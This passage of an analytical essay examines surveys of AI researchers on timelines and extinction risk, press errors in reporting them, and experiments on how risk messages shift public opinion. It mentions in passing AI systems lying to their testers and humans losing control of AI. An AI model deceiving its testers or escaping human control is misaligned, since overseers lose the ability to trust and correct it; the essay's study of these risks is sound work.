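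The risk figure is simpler, since it is the median of the probabilities that researchers give. In 2016 AI Impacts asked only about an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example. Since 2022 it has also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Both questions had a median of 5% in 2022 and 2023. The 10% in the latest wave comes from the extinction question.

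Another team surveyed 296 researchers in 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reported their results, which gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, so timelines had hardly moved in the six years before ChatGPT. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was only 2%, according to AI Impacts.

### Sooner, but hardly more dangerous

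Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and thousands of people signed two open letters about the dangers of AI. Researchers' timelines became much shorter, but their estimates of the risk did not rise.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even chance of machines doing every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
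| Mean chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Mean chance that losing control of AI causes extinction or similar | 20.5% | 19.4% |

Only about 150 people answered each extinction question in 2022, so a real change of a few points in either direction could have gone undetected in those means. Many more people answered the question about extremely bad outcomes, and the fall there is unlikely to be due to chance. The newly invited authors don't explain it either, since the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML had much the same opinions as everyone else where Grace and colleagues checked.

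One reason for the mismatch is that these risk questions have no date. Someone who moves her forecast from 2060 to 2047 can still think a bad outcome is just as likely, unless she thinks the extra years would have made AI safer. Respondents answer the question about extremely bad outcomes on the stated assumption that machines will one day do every task better than people. A closer date should still matter to them, because a researcher who was 40 in 2016 would be 85 in 2061, the forecast date in the first wave, but 66 in 2042, the forecast date in the latest.

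Researchers may also have found the new systems reassuring, because ChatGPT was impressive but mostly did what people asked. AI Impacts' figures aren't enough to tell whether the explanation is this or the missing date.

Oddly, forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, shifted less than the overall timeline. For the 32 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both waves, the forecasts moved only one year closer on average, and 11 of them moved further away. Respondents expected AI to manage most of the tasks within ten years, so those forecasts had less room to change, but the expected wait for AI that could do *everything* had shrunk by about a third. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' general sense of how fast AI was progressing more than their views about particular tasks.

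In the December 2024 wave, the timeline shortened by another five years and the median risk doubled, though the mean rose only about two points. Other answers barely changed. The share who called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern fell from 86% to 83%, and the same measure for large-scale manipulation of public opinion fell from 79% to 77%. The share who wanted more AI safety research went from about 70% in 2023 to 72% in 2024.

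So far, striking AI systems have mainly changed researchers' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. ChatGPT acted as a fire alarm in the sense that their timelines shortened after its release, but their estimates of the risk barely changed in the following year.

### What the wording does

In 2016, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task within about 45 years and every occupation within about 121 years. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore have been no later than the date for tasks, but it was 76 years later.

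Different researchers answered the two versions, so the gap doesn't show that any individual gave inconsistent answers. Grace and colleagues have found the gap in every wave. They don't know what causes it, but they list several possibilities. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem further off. Respondents may also picture physical work when they think of jobs but not when they think of tasks. Also, only respondents who get the version about tasks are told to assume that science continues without major disruption.

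A smaller change of wording also changes the answers a lot. Half the respondents receive fixed probabilities and supply the years, while the other half receive fixed years and supply the probabilities. In 2023, respondents who supplied years put an even chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. Counting the question about occupations, someone could have quoted 17, 34 or 93 years from the same survey.

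This affects trends much less than the estimates themselves, because AI Impacts keeps the wording the same. Even the 34-year estimate was shorter than the previous year's combined estimate of 37 years.

The median risk estimates look steadier, at 5% or 10% whichever question AI Impacts uses, but the means don't. In 2023, respondents gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 9%, but those who later answered the basic extinction question gave an average of 16.2%. AI Impacts uses extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so it shouldn't be the more likely of the two. The question format probably explains part of the gap. Researchers answered the first question by dividing 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, so raising one probability meant lowering another, while for the extinction question they gave a single number.

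Naming a cause also seems to raise respondents' estimates. Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in general, because the general case includes it. But in 2023, the question that mentioned loss of control had a median answer of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, compared with 5% and 16.2% for the general question. With samples of that size, chance would produce such a gap in the means less than one time in a hundred.

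All these questions are still similar. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated the risk of extinction from AI as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. If AI researchers responded the same way, their 5% estimate would mean very little.

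In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that a researcher who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably come across other small risks, give similar or slightly higher numbers. These are good reasons to doubt that the effect would be nearly as large among researchers. AI Impacts could test this by showing the lightning example to a random half of respondents in its next survey.

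For now, the surveys are much better evidence that researchers don't consider the danger negligible than that they put it at a specific figure, such as 5% or 10%.

### Who answers

Thomas Dietterich complained that many questions assume an existential-risk perspective, but this is truer of some parts of the questionnaire than others. According to AI Impacts, half of the 2023 respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rulers before they saw any mention of extinction. If the questions had offended many respondents, those people would have quit partway, but about 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page.

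Dietterich never started the survey, and completion rates don't show how many others didn't either. When Grace presented the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) online, one commenter argued that researchers who weren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey.

AI Impacts tries to prevent this by writing to every author it can reach and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". After a small trial in 2023 showed that payment raised the response rate, it offered everyone $50. In 2022, Grace varied the combination of logos on the invitations, including those of Oxford University and MIRI, and saw no clear difference in who replied, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment.

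The best test of whether enthusiasts explain the 5% median uses the answers of people who hardly think about the issue. AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%, and only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. Enthusiasts therefore can't explain the 5%, but this test doesn't cover people who refused to answer because they thought the questions were misguided.

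In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Grace inferred from a small informal poll that roughly a tenth of non-respondents might stay away because of their opinions. If all of those would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, 53% of everyone invited would still be at 5% or above, so the median would still be at least 5%. The median would be less secure if non-respondents were less worried across the board. It would fall below 5% if only 48% of them would have given 5% or more.

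Some 1,600 published AI researchers told AI Impacts in 2023 that the chance of an extremely bad outcome was at least 5%. Even if every non-respondent thought the risk was zero, that is enough to refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, which Grace says people used to make often.

The biases that AI Impacts could measure were small or would make the survey understate risk. Women were about a third less likely than average to reply and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to reply, and they gave higher risks and earlier dates. Portfolio adds that the December 2024 wave probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find participants.

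### Whether they would know

Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, who objected that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record". It also cites a 2012 study in which experts were no better than other people at predicting AI. Grace and colleagues largely accept this criticism. Their respondents know how to build AI systems, but that doesn't make them good forecasters, and their answers vary so widely that most of them must be wrong.

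Surveyed researchers may underestimate AI progress. In 2023, respondents thought AI would need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which OpenAI published with a collection of manuscripts in October 2026. Mathematicians will take time to check the manuscripts, but if a few of the results are correct and important, the forecast was almost two decades too late.

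Forecasting AI's abilities is also a different skill from judging whether AI will be dangerous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that many, though highly skilled in machine learning, had come across few of the basic ideas in AI safety. The experts least familiar with these ideas were the least concerned about AI risk.

Unconcerned researchers may have read less about the danger because they find it far-fetched, so the pattern doesn't show that reading more would worry them. The much larger AI Impacts survey also gives some reason for caution, since respondents who had hardly thought about the subject had the same median answer as everyone else. An experiment could settle the question by showing some researchers the arguments and comparing their views with those of researchers who hadn't seen them.

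### Other panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveys experts often and checks their forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and others, as well as members of the public. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

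The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Anyone who waits for the typical expert to be alarmed may therefore be warned late, because a development may be close or already here by the time the panel expects it.

The panel's median also hides wide disagreement. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave about an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical puzzles, by 2040, while another quarter gave only about 30%. We may not be able to tell which experts to believe about the long term by checking their short-term forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected machines to match humans at every task by 2030 predicted what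 AI would achieve in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, so that they can learn from each other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round study of 272 experts in late 2025. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. Their answers are more considered than those researchers give alone in a single survey, but participants may also drift towards the group's view simply because others hold it.

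The Delphi study also has a 10% figure, which is easy to confuse with the 10% from AI Impacts. The Delphi figure covers catastrophes far short of extinction and only the years to 2030, while the AI Impacts figure covers extinction or a similar loss of human power, with no time limit.

Definitions can matter even more than methods. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. According to Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% of them said AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. These answers are much earlier than AI Impacts' 2042 partly because Cybernews asked about a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is a far lower bar than outperforming everyone at everything. The Cybernews sample was also very small, and the two surveys were almost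 two years apart, with new AI systems released in between.

Researchers have also put the AI Impacts question to AI systems. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) covers 241 models from 33 developers. The headline figure matches the latest human median, but this is weak confirmation because language models learn from human writing, much of which quotes AI Impacts.

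### Signed statements and anonymous answers

The Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk in May 2023, about five months before AI Impacts sent out its third survey. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies.

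Signatories don't have to give a probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can sign the same statement. But their signatures are public. A junior researcher who sees her supervisor's name on the list learns that she can raise the subject with him. If she is waiting for somebody senior to go first, as in Granovetter's model, his signature may be enough for her to speak up. If he instead answers 20% in an anonymous survey, that helps her much less, because she won't know the answer was his.

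Anonymous surveys have other advantages. A company head who signs a public statement may like the idea that his product is powerful enough to end the world, while an unnamed researcher gains nothing by exaggerating. The AI Impacts survey also counts people who aren't worried, whereas a list of signatures doesn't show how many people read the statement and declined to sign. In 2023, 42% of the survey's respondents gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance.

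Politicians found the statement easy to use because they could point to hundreds of experts without explaining a median or a response rate. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address in September 2023, and the British prime minister Rishi Sunak quoted it in a speech the following month.

Answers to AI Impacts' October 2023 survey hardly changed, which suggests that the statement didn't persuade many researchers that AI was more dangerous. It could still have made it easier for researchers to admit to a worry they already had. An anonymous survey can't detect this, because respondents can admit to the worry without others knowing.

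In September 2026 several researchers went further than the signatories and publicly gave numerical estimates. Besides Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* lists about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The three estimates can't be meaningfully averaged, because Irving gave no date in the cited interview, while Williams was reportedly talking about the next three years, and only about a world with no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

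People who volunteer such numbers are also unusual. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed Irving and other current and former employees of AI companies talking about the danger. According to SMARTmania, Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are overrepresented and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to be filmed. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

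The named researchers had got the public's attention, and the anonymous survey is most useful as a way to check how unusual they were. Portfolio presented the December 2024 results as proof that the fear wasn't confined to a few loud insiders.

### How the press uses the figures

TIME's article *Katja Grace* accurately reported the 2023 result by describing what a majority of respondents thought. Some other coverage was less accurate. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, for example, gave 5% as the mean prediction when it was the median. The mean was more than three times as high.

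BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* said more than 1,500 researchers saw a 5% chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction, which sounds as if they all agreed on that number. The 1,500 may be the 58% of respondents who gave *at least* 5%, some of whom gave far more. BroBible also left out "disempowerment". Grace considers this a real problem, because some respondents wrote that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind, and the surveys can't separate the two.

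Specialists also make mistakes when they describe these surveys. Field writes that the median expert answered 2061 and that 10% of experts answered 2026. The 2061 figure comes from the 2016 wave, and AI Impacts reports a 10% chance of machines doing every task by a given year, not the share of researchers who named that year. Grace and colleagues write in one place that up to 51% of respondents gave "a greater than 10% chance" of extinction or a similar outcome, but their chart counts everyone who gave 10% or more. The difference matters because many people answer exactly 10%. AI Impacts' website calls the December 2024 wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts' own 2023 wave had 1,200 more respondents.

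The Forecasting Research Institute made a subtler error. It asked its expert panel what share of the members would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as if the experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance. But an expert could be nearly certain that progress will be rapid and still expect most of her colleagues to describe it differently. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after a forum user pointed out the error.

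IFLScience's mistake greatly understated the average researcher's concern, while BroBible's made the predicted outcome sound worse. Such errors make the figures less useful as impersonal evidence, since a person who repeats one at work may be corrected by a colleague who has read the paper.

People can also draw opposite conclusions from accurate figures. In the December 2024 wave, a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania took this as a sign that the field can't agree on anything, so outsiders have no consensus to defer to. One of his readers replied that a 2% and a 17% risk of extinction call for much the same policy, which is to greatly reduce the risk.

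Disagreement among experts about a risk can itself be a reason for caution. Nobody would board a plane if the airline's engineers couldn't agree whether it had a 1% or a 25% chance of crashing. But passengers can easily take another plane, while giving up advanced AI would mean giving up benefits that most surveyed AI researchers also expect. In 2023, 68% of those surveyed thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one.

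## Experiments that inform people about AI risk

People who have read that AI researchers see a 10% chance of disaster may be more worried than people who haven't. But reading this may not have caused the difference, because worried people are more likely to read articles about AI risk. Researchers can rule out this explanation by choosing at random who reads a warning. The two groups then start out alike on average, so any later difference between them comes from the warning or from chance.

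### Telling people how soon AI will arrive

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about AI replacing workers when they are given a closer date for it. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace workers ranging from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third, while the control group read no date. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

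According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, reading a forecast modestly raised concern about unemployment but did not affect policy preferences. Readers also expected automation slightly sooner, but not by a meaningful amount.

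Only the 2060 forecast raised worry by a statistically significant amount on its own. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more believable than a warning about the next few years, which is possible. But each group had only about 600 people, so an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would be missed more than half the time. All three forecasts may have had a similar small effect, with only one reaching significance by chance. The university's news story also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract.

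The main change in AI researchers' views since ChatGPT is that they expect advanced AI sooner. Menon and Zhang's result suggests that telling the public about these earlier forecasts would not alarm them much, at least about jobs. People may already have been too pessimistic about jobs to become much more so. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that most knew little about AI and automation, but pessimism about their effect on work was widespread.

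*No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) summarizes three similar experiments that Zhang had already run. Making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia's *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024) adds that the information did change what Zhang's participants believed about automation. It also cites an experiment by Gallego and colleagues in which information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change, but not for compensating the workers who lose out. Menon and Zhang, however, found no effect on support for limiting automation. This conflict is unfortunate because slowing down is the policy that matters most for AI risk.

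### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effects of warnings about AI risk. They ran three experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, on one of three topics: catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

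Critics of the extinction debate often complain that it distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. Hoes and Gilardi therefore measured whether the catastrophe headlines also changed people's views of present harms. The table compares readers of those headlines with the control group.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
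| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
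| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of these were true, three or four would, on average, look significant at the usual 5% level.

Reading the headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point out of five. The effect is small, but it appeared in both February and June, and people read only five headlines.

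However, the capability question was muddled. It asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, so someone who thinks AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't might answer high or low. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. The quarter-point rise was in answers to the muddled question, so it doesn't measure how much the headlines changed how likely readers thought a catastrophe was.

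The experiments showed no consistent sign that catastrophe headlines distracted readers from AI's present harms. In May, people who read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a nearly significant difference, but in the larger June experiment such readers rated it slightly higher. In February, they rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, perhaps because some of their concern about catastrophe spread to AI in general. Even after reading about catastrophe, people thought it was less likely than present harms.

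Since the control group read nothing, part of the change could come from reading any news about AI. Hoes and Gilardi excluded earlier participants from each new experiment, so nobody answered twice, and the results don't show whether the quarter-point change lasts and grows with further headlines or disappears by the next morning. To find out, researchers would have to show some people such headlines once and others every week, then question both groups again a few months later.

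### Using a capable AI system

Grace thought that a worried person could get people to listen by asking "have you seen GPT-3?" In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. It involved 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts, though 23% said they never used it. Each participant did three work tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

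Using ChatGPT made people less worried about AI. They were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to agree that AI poses a serious threat to humanity and that the government should limit some forms of it. They were also 5 to 8 points more likely to think AI would benefit people like them and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. On average, they were no more afraid of losing their own jobs.

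This makes sense, because most of the people who used ChatGPT found it useful or very useful. They learned that it could help with tasks like writing an email, which gave them no reason to think it might be dangerous. Holly Elmore had the opposite reaction to ChatGPT, but she had spent years thinking about what a talking machine would imply. A capability demonstration may frighten people who already connect capability with danger and reassure those who connect it with getting work done.

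The ChatGPT users also supported government-funded retraining more strongly, even though they were no more worried about their own jobs. Haslberger and colleagues think the users were concerned about other workers. The users' support for this policy rose even as their fear of AI fell, whereas in Menon and Zhang's experiment concern rose without any change in policy views.

The result may not apply to today's systems, which can do far more than ChatGPT could in 2023, or to people who had never opened an account. It is also weak evidence about the effects of demonstrations designed to show danger. Watching an AI system lie to its testers could well have the opposite effect to getting help with an email, but no randomized experiment seems to have tested this on the public.

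### Telling people what experts think

A more direct test of Grace's argument would be to tell some people what share of AI researchers see a serious chance of extinction, tell others nothing, and compare how worried the two groups are and how willing they are to raise the subject. No published randomized study seems to have done this. A trial registered in June 2026, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, randomly assigns people to one of three videos, but its listed outcomes concern jobs, income, redistribution and regulation.

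The closest evidence comes from research on scientific consensus. In climate research, the usual message is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. According to the gateway belief model, such a message might work by raising a reader's estimate of how many scientists agree. This makes her more likely to believe them, and that belief makes her more willing to support action.

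*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applies the model to AI in two preregistered experiments. Consensus messages raised participants' estimates of how much scientists agreed, which led to more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. These beliefs and hope increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. The effect through beliefs was stronger when scientists seemed less able to work together effectively, while the effect through hope was stronger when they seemed more able.

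These are indirect effects, which researchers calculate by multiplying the steps. Suppose a message raises a reader's estimate of expert agreement by 20 points, every 10 points goes with 0.2 more belief on a seven-point scale, and each point of belief goes with half a point more support. The indirect effect is 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2 points of support. But random assignment establishes cause and effect only for the first step. People who like AI may both support AI research and assume that experts agree with them, which would make the later steps look stronger than they are. A message can also annoy some readers and lower their support, so total support may not rise even when there is an indirect effect.

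The result might not carry over to AI risk. The hopeful readers became keener on AI research, whereas people who warn about AI risk often want to slow some of it down. A message about extinction also can't rely on hope in the same way unless it offers a way to prevent extinction.

AI researchers also lack the consensus about extinction that climate scientists have about warming. An accurate message would have to be something like "half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance", from which readers would also learn that the experts are divided.

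Readers may also change their minds about the experts. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), based on an experiment with 2,545 Americans, argues that people use a consensus message to draw conclusions about climate scientists as well as about the climate. Someone who finds extinction by AI absurd could read the 10% figure and decide that AI researchers have poor judgment.

A further doubt about all consensus research is that a person who has just read "97%" may simply repeat the number when asked how many scientists agree, or give the answer the researcher seems to want. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* examines this objection and concludes that the climate messages do correct misperceptions. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) tested the messages outside the laboratory, in short doorstep conversations with 158 Americans. The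 model therefore has reasonable support on climate change, where the experts do agree.

### Before and after, with no comparison group

Several studies measured people's views of AI risk without a control group that had received no warning. Self-selection and demand effects are likely to distort these results. Self-selection means that the people who choose to take part differ from those who don't. A demand effect occurs when participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly.

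In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI systems as thinking and deciding changes public perceptions of AI. They randomly assigned 815 Americans to read different packets of articles, and the wording made little difference. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave 97 of them a "Doomsday" packet, which warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

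After reading the articles, these 97 people had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views changed about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to AI risk. The result for society is the most trustworthy because Hou and colleagues asked exactly the same question before and after the reading. For safety testing and loss of control, they asked different questions before and after. If the later questions tended to get more negative answers, confidence would seem to fall even if the articles had no effect.

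Self-selection is a minor problem here, since people signed up for a study of views on AI and the alarming packet was assigned at random. Demand effects are harder to dismiss, because readers could easily guess why they were answering the same questions again. Hou and colleagues could have avoided the problem of the changed questions by comparing the 97 with the 718 people who read neutral packets.

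The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 had chosen to hear a talk about AI killing everyone. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered matching surveys before and after the event. Soares and Kestin also wrote up the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

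Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, assuming that AI companies face little outside interference, rose from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range (40–60%) to the next (60–80%). The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people picked the same range both times.

| How much they had heard about AI risk before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
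| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

Newcomers' estimates changed the most, though they started out much the same as everyone else's. Bayesian updating predicts this, because people who already know an argument have already taken it into account. But a confident speaker may also sway newcomers more easily. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only at the end, when people surprised by the talk might have underestimated how much they had known before it. The fall in experts' estimates is based on two people, so it is very weak evidence.

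Self-selection makes it hard to say how the talk would affect other people. Those who attend such an event may be unusually open to its message, but they also had less room to move up than a typical audience. Some of the 40 attendees who answered only the first round may have been unpersuaded. If none of the 40 had changed their minds, the average rise would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Anonymous polling helps limit demand effects, but respondents had just heard an hour-long argument for a high number.

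Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reported much larger changes in a pilot study with 100 Americans. Each spent about three minutes reading one of four short texts about AI risk, then said how it had affected their concern. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, and 21% said much more.

Demand effects could easily explain much of this. Wilson did not measure concern before the reading, but asked participants how much the reading had changed them, which makes the study's purpose obvious. Twenty of the participants were friends and relatives who, by Wilson's account, had listened to months of talk about AI risk. The other 80 came from an online panel, so self-selection is a smaller worry for them.

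Wilson also misreads the pilot's statistics, treating an effect size of 0.228 as evidence that the texts had a moderate impact on concern. That number measures how much the four texts differed from each other in their effects. It would have been zero if all four had greatly raised concern by the same amount. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 18% of the time, so the pilot doesn't show that any text worked better than the rest.

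One of the texts cited the 5% figure from AI Impacts, an open letter, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who ranks AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Even a large, well-controlled version of the study couldn't separate the effect of the survey figure from the effects of the letter and Ord's view.

### Ranking messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to find out which messages would get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. Messages about jobs came first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

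This method measures only how messages compare. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12% of people to sign a petition, one about children 11% and one about extinction 10%. If people judged this correctly, they would rank the extinction message last every time, although it works almost as well as the others. The same ranking could appear if none of the messages persuaded anybody.

Self-selection matters less here than at Harvard, because Trippenbach and colleagues used quotas and weighted their sample to resemble the country. Forced choices also limit demand effects, because respondents can't rate everything as compelling to please the researchers. But respondents were guessing what would make them act, and in the same team's focus groups, people who cared deeply about their jobs rarely connected that concern with politics.

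The ranking also depends on the particular messages. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the mental health theme, and three sentences about extinction can't represent every way of explaining it. The abstract says that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 in the detailed results.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low ranking partly by people's reluctance to think about death. They also suggest that people respond to dangers they can relate to their own lives. The second explanation fits the ranking better, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind but ranked higher. A better test would send each message to a separate random group, leave one group without any message, and count how many people in each group actually sign a petition. Counting signatures is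 practical, since Boffa and colleagues recorded them on Change.org in their study of AI and jobs.

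## Opinion before and after striking AI systems

Researchers have to judge ChatGPT's effect on opinion by comparing people's views before and after its release, because they couldn't randomly assign who heard about it. This works best when a pollster has asked the same question many times. In one of the clearest series, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

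| Wave | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In a Pew survey two weeks later, the share of respondents who were mainly concerned about AI was only one point higher than a year before. It then rose 14 points in less than eight months and has stayed within two points of that level in every later survey. At the pace of the first two surveys, it would have risen by less than a point in those eight months, so the increase looks like a sudden jump. The earlier pace is only a rough guide, because Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021.

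ChatGPT may not have caused the step by itself. In the same eight months, OpenAI released GPT-4, thousands of people signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about them. Someone who became concerned in May 2023 could have been reacting to a chatbot or to news coverage of Hinton's warnings. The December result suggests that ChatGPT's release alone didn't immediately alarm many people, though many had probably not tried it yet.

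The answer options may also make the change look more sudden than it was. Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share of people who felt equally excited and worried fell by ten percentage points, and the share who felt mainly excited fell by five. Someone who had felt both equally needed to become only slightly more worried to change their answer.

AI systems became far more capable between August 2023 and June 2026, but the share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI didn't change. If every striking system had made the public a little more concerned, that share should have kept rising. But someone who is already more concerned than excited can become much more worried without changing her answer, so worry could have grown even though the share stayed the same.

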